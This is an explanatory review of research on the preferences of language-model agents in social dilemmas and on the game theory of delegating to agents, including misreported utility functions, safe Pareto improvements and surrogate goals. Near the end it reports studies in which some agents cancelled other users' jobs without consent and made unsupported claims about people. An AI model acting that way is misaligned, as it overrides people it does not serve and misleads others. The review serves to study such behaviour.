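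Each game lasted one to five rounds against a scripted partner. Some partners always did the same thing, while others copied the model's last move, punished a low contribution for one round, made up for a shortfall, or held back when the stock was low. The prompt included the partner's rule, which should make the model less likely to mispredict the partner's moves. Abels and colleagues wrote 500 scenarios for each game and ran 100 of them ten times each to see how much a model's choices varied between runs.

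They tested three openly available models of similar size, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played without a persona and with each of 24 personas. The personas combined concern for money, inequality and the environment in different ways, and those that valued money put their own payoff first, the partner's first, or both equally. The prompts described these priorities in words, without numbers. The environmental persona, for example, wanted whatever was best for the environment and did not care about anyone's payoff for its own sake. Twenty-three personas had target weights to compare with the estimates, and the other did not care about money, inequality or the environment.

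The models also took 15 separate elicitation tests, most of them established instruments from economics and psychology. For example, they divided tokens between themselves and a passive recipient, or chose between keeping tokens and giving them to an environmental cause. The researchers fitted the same utility function to these answers. They included only precision and lapses in the error model, because one-off choices involve no planning or repetition.

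### Generous in tests, selfish in games

Without a persona, the three models appeared to have different preferences in the elicitation tests than in the games. In the tests, a was about 1/2 for all three, meaning they weighed their own payoff and the recipient's about equally, but it was close to 0 in every game. The models also put a high weight on the environment in the tests, but much less in the games and almost none in the common-pool dilemma.

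Poor planning can't explain the whole gap. Abels and colleagues used the parameters from the elicitation tests to predict choices in the final round of each game, where there is nothing left to plan. In all three games, all three models earned more for themselves than predicted.

But the two settings differed in other ways. A recipient in the tests gets only what the model hands over, whereas a partner in the games receives 10 tokens a round and makes its own choices. A person might reasonably be generous to the recipient but not to the partner. The amount of reasoning may also have differed, since the paper's supporting information specifies low reasoning effort for the tests and gives no level for the games.

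Reasoning can strongly affect such choices. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four older models on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player always does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The three larger models cooperated every time when they answered immediately, and moved towards defection when they reasoned first. Running the elicitation tests and the final rounds at the same reasoning effort would show how much of the gap comes from differences in reasoning.

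The results also differ between studies. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook and colleagues estimated that most models strongly dislike unequal splits, but here g, the weight on the payoff gap, was near zero in both the tests and the games. The utility functions may explain part of the disagreement. When a player who is ahead gives something away, the partner's payoff rises and the gap shrinks. Cook and colleagues' function has a term for the gap but none for the partner's payoff, so all such giving counts as inequality aversion. In the function used here, it can count toward a, the weight on the partner's payoff. The models and tasks also differed, so the utility functions are unlikely to explain the whole disagreement.

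### How closely the models followed their personas

Giving the models personas greatly changed their choices. The table compares the estimates with the persona targets, first across all the weights and then for the purely environmental persona, whose target for e is 1.

| Setting | Correlation with targets | Estimated e, environmental persona |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 0.89 | 0.879 |
| Collective-risk dilemma | 0.92 | 0.985 |
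| Common-pool dilemma | 0.87 | 0.423 |
| Elicitation tests | 0.83 | 0.945 |

The high correlations come largely from the extremes. For personas with a target of 0 for a, the average estimate from the games was 0.05, and for those with a target of 1 it was 0.93. The estimates distinguished intermediate targets less clearly. Targets of 1/3 and 1/2 for m gave averages of 0.47 and 0.48, although these figures combine personas that also differed in other ways. A user could therefore rely on these models to distinguish "help your partner" from "help yourself", but not to follow a precise balance between the two.

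The result for the environmental persona in the common-pool dilemma is hard to interpret. The models may have followed the instruction less faithfully there, or misjudged how extraction affects the stock. The scenarios may also have been less informative. For example, when the stock is full and regrows by 10 units a round, the players can together put in up to 10 units of effort and still leave the stock full. A model that put in effort to earn tokens in this case would do no environmental harm, but its choices would count as evidence that it places some weight on money. Comparing only scenarios in which every unit of effort lowers the stock would help separate these explanations.

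Personas had less effect in Cook and colleagues' experiments, where prompt framing shifted models' choices more reliably. One likely reason for the difference is that the prompts here explicitly specify what the model should value.

### Which parts of the model improve prediction

Good estimates should also predict choices in new scenarios. Abels and colleagues fitted their model to three quarters of the scenarios in each game, predicted choices in the rest, and compared the results with four simpler versions:

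| Preferences | Errors allowed |
|---|---|
| Persona targets | None |
| Persona targets | Precision only |
| Persona targets | All five |
| Fitted to choices | None |

The full model generally predicted choices better than all of these. Its advantage over the third version is the most informative, because both allow the same errors and differ only in whether preferences can depart from the persona's. Some of those departures must therefore be regular enough to predict new choices.

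The advantage over the last version shows that allowing for errors helps, but not which errors matter. A version that allows no errors gives almost zero probability to any action except the one it ranks best, so a single surprising choice counts heavily against it. Adding precision alone might fix most of this. The researchers did not test fitted preferences with only precision, or remove discounting, one-step planning, repetition and lapses one at a time, so the separate contribution of each is unknown.

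They also tested whether parameters from one game predicted choices in another. In most cases, including every transfer to the collective-risk dilemma, the transferred parameters predicted the right action more often than a perfect planner with the persona's target weights. Parameters from the collective-risk dilemma also transferred best, predicting choices in the other two games better than those games' parameters predicted each other's, for all three models and on all six measures of accuracy. This may be because the game shares features with both of the others. Contributing means giving something up now, as in the public goods game, and cooperation can prevent a collective disaster, as in the common-pool dilemma.

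This is better evidence of stable preferences than the elicitation tests, but the researchers transferred the error parameters along with the preferences. A model that tends to repeat its last move in one game probably does so in the next, and that alone would improve the predictions. Transferring only m, a, g and e, and refitting the error parameters, would show how much the preferences contribute. The benchmark was also easy to beat on some measures because it allowed for no errors.

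### When the partner's rule is a secret

Outside an experiment, a model rarely has access to its partner's rule, so its forecasts of the partner's moves can be badly wrong. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) tracked a model's beliefs about its opponent during its reasoning. Against an opponent that copied its last move, the model ended almost half of the rounds with the wrong view of that opponent. It learned to cooperate when it identified the opponent correctly and tended to defect when it didn't. An analyst who assumed the model's forecasts were correct would read much of this defection as selfishness.

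A correct forecast doesn't guarantee a sensible choice either. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) used linear probes to decode information about opponents from three models' activations, such as how often an opponent played each action or which card it held. The probes were usually more accurate than the models' own answers to the same questions. Choosing the best action given the decoded information would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games.

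This finding shows that a poor result can come from a failure to use available information, even when the rules are disclosed. It does not prove that the models acted against their beliefs, because a probe can find information that a model never uses. The precision and lapse parameters can account for random failures of this kind. But if a model consistently fails to use the fact that its partner will copy it, the five error parameters may not describe the mistake well, and the estimated preferences could be wrong.

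The utility function has a similar limit, because it can only attribute choices to the four things it contains: payoffs, inequality, the environment and error. A model might refuse to contribute because its partner was unfair in the last round, or contribute on the principle that everyone should. The method would have to explain both choices as some mixture of those four. This is less of a problem for auction bids, because profit is a reasonable first guess at what an advertiser wants.

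### Whether the models were playing to win

The prompts without a persona did not specify a goal for the model. A model given a prompt about tokens, earnings and rounds may infer that the user wants a high score. A value of *a* near zero would then reflect the model's interpretation of the task, and could change completely in a setting that looked less like a game.

*Exploit or conform?* (Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2026) found signs of this in the same three models. A user asked for advice on a game in which both players gain $3 if at least one of them pays $1.50, which they split if both pay. The user does best if only the other player pays. The prompt also gave the share of the user's community who thought paying was good.

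When the prompt did not explain why this share mattered, the models generally recommended paying less often as it rose, as if a cooperative community were an opportunity to save money. The trend reversed when the user also claimed to care about fitting in with the community and being consistent. In the first case, the models seem to have assumed the most obvious goal, making money, because the prompt gave them none. The strong effect of personas also fits this interpretation, since a model that readily puts its partner first when asked is unlikely to be firmly committed to keeping its own tokens.

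An agent's default behaviour still matters to someone who deploys it, because users often leave their goals unstated. But that behaviour may depend on how the game is described. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) described each of seven economic tasks in 40 ways without changing the payoffs. They fitted a model of behaviour to some descriptions and tested whether it could replace one fitted directly to a new description. On a scale from 0 (interchangeable) to 1, the average discrepancy was 0.05 for lotteries, 0.46 for public goods games and 0.53 for dictator games.

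This measure can exaggerate the practical difference, because a small shift in many predictions can produce a large discrepancy. Most of the models were also small and are now old. Still, wording mattered far more in games about sharing than in lotteries, and Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game and one wording of each persona. Their estimates could therefore be consistent across the three games partly because all three descriptions presented the choice in similar terms, as being about tokens and a community.

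Results also depend on which models are tested. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang et al., 2026) gave 15 models realistic high-stakes dilemmas, such as whether a country should limit autonomous weapons while its rival makes the same decision. In the 490 prisoner's dilemma scenarios, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the cooperative action 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2% of the time. Because models differ this much, we cannot infer how others would act from the near-zero concern for a partner found in three mid-sized models.

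## What happens when an agent is given the wrong utility function

In most of these social dilemmas, the partner followed a fixed rule regardless of what the model valued. A partner that learns can adapt to the other agent's goals, so an error in one agent's utility function may change what both agents do. A user can sometimes gain by deliberately giving an agent the wrong function.

### Why a firm might mislead its own agent

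Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, sell the same product, and each has an agent that decides how much to produce. If they produce q₁ and q₂ units, the price exceeds the cost of a unit by:

12 − q₁ − q₂

A firm's profit is this margin times its output. Alder's profit is highest when its agent produces (12 − q₂)/2, and Birch's when its agent produces (12 − q₁)/2. Agents that follow these rules settle at 4 units each. The margin is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

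Now suppose Alder tells its agent that a unit costs 3 less than it really does. The agent calculates a margin of 15 − q₁ − q₂ and produces more. This lowers the price, so Birch's agent produces less. They settle at 6 units for Alder and 3 for Birch. The true margin is 3, so Alder earns 18 and Birch earns 9.

Alder's agent produces more than the most profitable output. With Birch at 3 units, Alder would earn the most, 20.25, by producing 4.5. But if Alder's agent cut back to 4.5, Birch's agent would expand again, and both would end up back at 4. The false cost helps Alder because it commits the agent to a high output.

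The economist John Vickers made this argument in 1985 about managers who earn more when they produce more. Fershtman and Judd applied it in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) to managers whose pay depends on both profits and revenue. Such a manager gives costs less weight than the owners do. If a unit costs $10 and the manager's bonus counts only 70% of costs, the manager will act as if the unit costs $7.

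Birch can mislead its agent too. Each firm's best response to the other is then to understate its cost by 2.4. The agents produce 4.8 units each, and each firm earns only 11.52. Neither firm can improve on this alone, since a firm that told its agent the true cost while the other kept understating would earn 10.24.

The best distortion depends on how the firms compete. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms set prices for slightly different products, owners do better by making their managers less aggressive. For example, suppose production is free and the number of units each firm sells is 4 minus its own price plus its rival's price. Agents told the true cost both charge 4. If Alder tells its agent that a unit costs 3, the agent charges 6, and Birch's agent responds by charging 5. If both firms choose their best distortion, each tells its agent that a unit costs 4, and both agents charge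 8.

| Profits (Alder, Birch) | Competing on quantity | Competing on price |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms tell the truth | 16, 16 | 16, 16 |
| Only Alder misleads its agent | 18, 9 | 18, 25 |
| Both mislead their agents | 11.52, 11.52 | 32, 32 |

When the firms compete on quantity, their distortions lower prices and benefit customers, but when they compete on price, customers pay twice as much. This happens even though the firms never agreed on anything and each agent only maximised what it took to be its firm's profit.

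### The rival has to respond

Alder gains only because Birch's agent changes its behaviour. Suppose the firms compete on quantity, the agents choose only once, and Birch doesn't know about the false cost. A secret distortion then affects only the agent that has it, and moves that agent away from its most profitable choice. Birch's agent expects Alder to produce 4 units and produces 4 itself. Alder's agent produces 5.5, so Alder earns 13.75 instead of 16.

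Announcing a false cost isn't enough either, because Alder could secretly tell its agent the true one. If Birch's agent believed the announcement and produced 3, Alder would then earn 20.25. Birch should therefore ignore the announcement unless something binds Alder to it, such as a published contract.

Repeated play can make disclosure unnecessary. Birch's agent doesn't need to know why Alder is producing 5.5 units, only that its own best output has fallen to 3.25. Alder's agent responds with 5.875, and the two keep adjusting until Alder produces 6 units and Birch produces 3.

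### Declaring false payoffs to learning agents

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies this situation for users of no-regret learners. An advertiser, for example, might enter the value of a click on a website and leave the bidding to an agent. The agent learns from the utility function its user declares, which may differ from the user's true utility function, by which the results are valued. The users are therefore playing a "meta-game" in which each chooses what to declare.

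When firms choose quantities, as Alder and Birch do, the average play of any no-regret learners approaches the Nash equilibrium for the declared costs. The profits calculated above therefore apply even if neither firm learns what the other declared.

Kolumbus and Nisan also give an example based on matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Ruth's agent picks a row and Carl's picks a column. Ruth's payoff is listed first.

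| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Bottom | −1, 3 | 1, −1 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable, because one agent would always do better by switching. In the only equilibrium, each agent randomises in proportions that make the other's two actions equally good. Ruth's agent plays Top 2/3 of the time and Carl's plays Left 2/5 of the time.

Suppose Ruth tells her agent that the combination of Top and Left is worth 1 to her, when it is really worth 2. Top now seems less valuable to her agent, so it starts to play Bottom more. That makes Left more attractive to Carl's agent, which could win 3 by playing it. As Carl's agent moves towards Left, Top becomes worth playing again. On average, Ruth's agent still plays Top 2/3 of the time, but Carl's agent now plays Left half the time. Ruth therefore gets the real payoff of 2 more often, and her average payoff rises from 1/5 to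 1/3.

Carl can do something similar by understating the payoff of 3. The table shows the users' true average payoffs for several pairs of declarations.

| Ruth declares (truth: 2) | Carl declares (truth: 3) | Chance of Top | Chance of Left | Ruth's payoff | Carl's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2/3 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
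| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/5 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/3 |

Both users do better by declaring 1 than by telling the truth, but they won't keep these declarations, because each could gain by changing theirs again. In the last row, which is the equilibrium of the meta-game, both declarations are false, and both users earn exactly what they would have earned by telling the truth. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that this happens in all two-by-two games of this type.

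Honesty is an equilibrium of the meta-game only under fairly narrow conditions:

| Kind of game | When honesty can be an equilibrium | What happens if both users misreport |
|---|---|---|
| One user has an action that is best whatever the other does | That user would not gain by committing to a different action | In the published example, both users gain |
| Two firms choose quantities | One firm would produce nothing anyway, or both have zero costs | Both usually lose, unless one drives the other out of the market |
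| Two-by-two games like matching pennies | The equilibrium stays the same when the players swap roles | Both end up with their honest payoffs |

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and a person who bids directly can do no better than to bid the true value. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so people bid less than the item is worth to them. Kolumbus and Nisan showed in a companion paper that this reverses when people bid through agents that use a class of common learning algorithms. These users do best to declare their true values to their agents in first-price auctions but have reason to misreport them in second-price auctions.

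These results concern long-run averages, and language models don't reliably have low regret. A user also needs to know a lot about the other side to choose a profitable lie. If Ruth declared 3 instead of 1 while Carl told the truth, her payoff would fall to 1/9.

### Errors that nobody chose

An accidental error is like a distortion in a random direction. If Alder's agent underestimates the cost of a unit by 3, Alder earns 18. If it overestimates the cost by 3, the agents settle at 2 units for Alder and 5 for Birch, and Alder earns 10. If both errors are equally likely, Alder earns 14 on average, 2 less than with an accurate agent. Birch earns either 9 or 25, an average of 17. So Birch faces more risk, but only Alder loses money on average from its agent's errors.

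In bargaining, an error in the utility function can also prevent a deal. Suppose a hotel room is worth $200 to a buyer. If the seller's cost is no higher than the value given to the buyer's agent, the agents agree on a price halfway between the two. Otherwise, they make no deal. The table shows the buyer's actual gain.

| Value in the buyer's agent | Seller's cost $100 | Seller's cost $170 | Seller's cost $210 |
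|---|---|---|---|
| $200 (correct) | $50 | $15 | No deal |
| $160 | $70 | No deal | No deal |
| $240 | $30 | −$5 | −$25 |

An agent that overestimates the room's value pays too much, mostly to the seller's benefit. An agent that underestimates it gets a better price from a low-cost seller but loses the deal with a seller whose cost is $170, leaving both sides worse off. Errors of this size are realistic, given how inconsistent language models' hotel valuations were in Ford and colleagues' tests.

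An agent may instead have the right utility function but a wrong belief about what the other side will do. If Alder's agent knows the true cost but expects Birch to produce 2 units instead of 4, it will produce 5. An agent that understates the cost by 2 and correctly expects Birch to produce 4 will also produce 5, so we can't tell from this choice alone which mistake the agent made.

An agent with the wrong belief about Birch's output can correct it by observing how much Birch produces. But experience won't correct a wrong cost if the agent uses that cost to calculate the profit from each output. To find the error, someone has to compare the agent's results with the firm's actual accounts.

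Learning about the other agent can also determine which of several equilibria the agents reach. In *Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*, Rădulescu, Verstraeten and colleagues (2020) simulated agents that knew the results of each action but not how much the other agent valued them. When only one agent modelled the other's behaviour, play was more likely to reach that agent's preferred equilibrium.

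### Whether distorted preferences survive

If some accidental distortions are profitable, they may spread without anyone planning it, for example because users copy the agents that earn the most. Economists have studied the same process in biological and cultural evolution, where preferences that bring higher payoffs become more common.

*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) proves that in almost every game with continuously variable actions, and for almost every type of distortion of a player's preferences, some degree of distortion benefits that player. Selection will therefore not produce a population that purely maximises its true payoffs. Depending on the game, the beneficial distortion might be a little altruism or a little spite.

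Their argument separates the direct effect of a distortion, which comes from the player's own worse choices, from the indirect effect, which comes from how others respond. Suppose Alder's agent understates its cost by 0.3. If Birch kept producing 4 units, Alder would lose about 0.02, because small departures from the best output barely reduce profit. Once Birch's agent cuts its production in response, Alder gains 0.38 overall. For small distortions, the indirect effect is almost always much larger than the direct one, so a small distortion in the right direction benefits the player.

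The main proof assumes that players can observe each other's preferences perfectly. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) shows that which outcomes are stable depends heavily on this assumption. If nobody can observe preferences, any stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium for the true payoffs. The indirect effect disappears, so a distortion that changes a player's choices can only hurt that player or make no difference. If preferences are fully observable, a stable outcome must instead be efficient, which rules out races like the one that left Alder and Birch with 11.52 each.

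The results are less clear when players only partially observe each other's preferences. Heifetz and colleagues give an example in which distortions survive even though players observe them with some error. According to *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017), an occasional signal that fully reveals an opponent's preferences can upset an otherwise stable equilibrium, but a signal that reveals almost nothing cannot, however often players receive it, if each player would strictly lose by leaving the equilibrium. For users of AI agents, a rare chance to inspect a rival's instructions could therefore matter more than constant vague hints about them.

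### False payoffs that help both sides

Two users can also agree to give their agents false utility functions so that both users benefit. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each sends a representative, who can demand the desert or yield it, with or without bringing an army. Coming without an army is too dangerous because the other side could invade, so both bring one. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war.

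The countries could instead sign a binding agreement to send their representatives without armies. They would also instruct the representatives to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war:

| Representatives' choices | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs in the instructions | True payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| One demands, one yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
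| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands, but a clash no longer causes a war. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, because neither country does worse whatever the representatives choose. For example, if each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, the agreement raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the countries don't have to know those odds, or agree about them, to see that they will benefit.

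This relies on the representatives acting on the false payoffs. Under the true payoffs in the last column, demanding is always better than yielding. It gives 1 instead of 0 if the other side demands, and 2 instead of 1 if the other side yields. A country could therefore gain by secretly telling its representative the truth, and gain even more by secretly sending an army, which is worth 5 against an unarmed rival. So each country must bind itself to its instructions, on the condition that the other does the same.

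Later proposals relax some of these requirements. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, consider promises that others can check after the game, such as a promise not to use certain actions. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), the players use programs that can renegotiate. If their original choices would lead to a wasteful outcome, the programs replace it with one that is better for both players.

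*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) also brings in outside money. It uses the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. If both dare, each loses 9. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Their combined payoff is therefore −18 if both dare and 6 otherwise.

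The players agree to choose "dare" or "swerve" only as labels, and then to carry out a harmless outcome worth 6 in total. They make payments so that each receives the payoff their labels imply. If both chose "dare", a surplus of 24 is left over, which they must give away because keeping it would make daring more attractive. So they sell the right to that surplus to an outsider before they play. In the equilibrium where each dares a sixth of the time, both dare in one game out of 36 on average, so the right is worth 24/36, or 2/3. The sale raises their expected total from 5⅓ to 6, the maximum possible in the game.

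The scheme works only if the sale doesn't change how the players choose their labels. The players may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, because a game often has several that favour different players. Sauerberg and Oesterheld simulated 50,000 random games at each of seven sizes and found that allowing payments between players made safe improvements much more common. Payments also tended to make it harder to agree on an improvement, because the players then had to bargain over money too.

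### Giving a language model a surrogate goal

Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob leaves a local market. Bob could give his AI agent the extra goal of preventing Alice from burning $100, and make it care about this exactly as much as about preventing the advertising. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and at the same cost. If the agent refuses and Alice burns the money, Bob's business suffers no harm.

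Unlike a policy of refusing every threat, this leaves Alice no worse off, so she has no reason to resist it. But she must believe the agent really has the new goal. She may still threaten the advertising, since both threats now work equally well. Bob could discourage this by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could adopt such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat. For each scenario, they sampled 20 answers to see how often a model gave in, and compared its response to the money-burning threat with its original response to the ordinary one. The main methods were:

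- Prompting: explain surrogate goals to the model and ask it to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning: train the model to answer money-burning threats as it previously answered ordinary ones.
- Three separate prompts: ask the model whether a message contains a money-burning threat, have it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then have it answer the rewritten version.

Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, the three-prompt method came close, and simple prompting did much worse. In the three-prompt method, the model that answers never sees the surrogate threat. This matters because a model that knows Bob won't really be harmed may refuse more often, just as a representative who knows a clash is harmless may demand more.

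The researchers also checked for side effects that could lead an agent to waste Bob's money on protecting other people's banknotes. They used 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-prompt method changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9. Simple prompting changed them by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned first and by more than 10 when they didn't.

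The experiment used old models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the researchers had to adjust the prompts to get usable behaviour. Before that, some models never gave in to threats, which made it trivial to treat all threats alike, and others gave in even to pointless ones. The experiment shows that a developer can make an agent respond to two threats in nearly the same way. It had no live opponent, so it doesn't show that a real Alice would trust the agent and switch to the harmless threat.

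### When each user has a separate agent

Agents can also serve their users badly even when the users are honest about what they want. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a team of agents, each working for one user, with a single coordinator that worked for everyone. The comparison used up to five models and 77 scenarios, in which researchers shared a limited budget for running AI jobs, programmers competed to merge code before a deadline, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups arranged meals or trips together.

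The table gives scores for two of the models when team members could communicate. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible. The third shows how often the clinic both gave an urgent patient an appointment in time and rebooked the patient who lost theirs.

| | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared job budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
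| Merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group bookings, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did. The request was sent to the agent that placed the order in 94% to 99% of cases, but it was in that agent's context at the time of ordering in only 47% to 67%, because the agent often checked out before reading its messages.

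These agents were mostly acting on incomplete information about the other users, so a more accurate utility function for their own user would not have solved the problem. When failed runs were repeated with a software check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded for Opus 5 and 62% for Sonnet 5. When they were repeated without the check, 46% and 30% succeeded, so the check accounts for only part of the improvement.

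Missing information doesn't explain every failure. When the facts arrived over several calls and Opus 5's team failed to book an urgent patient, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of cases. The agents often offered the patient a later appointment instead of moving a routine one. Clearer instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers raised the team's overall success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

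The people who bore the cost were often not the users of the agents that caused it. When several agents shared the job budget, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved more total value than other runs of the same scenario, so a score for the whole group would hide the loss to the users whose jobs disappeared. (Another language model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers did not check its judgments against people's.)

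The agents also passed on false information. In more than half of the group bookings by Claude teams, at least one agent made a claim about a person that its information didn't support. Paliskara and colleagues did not show that these claims caused the poor results, but another agent that believed such a claim would be acting on the wrong preferences for that person.

No user in these scenarios lied to an agent, although some would have had a reason to. In the shared-budget setting, an agent knew how important its user's jobs were only from the user's opening message. A researcher who exaggerated a deadline might have won a larger share of the budget, but if everyone had done so, the agents would have had no way to tell which jobs mattered most. One could test this by exaggerating one user's deadlines, then everyone's, and measuring how much of the jobs' true value the team still achieves.
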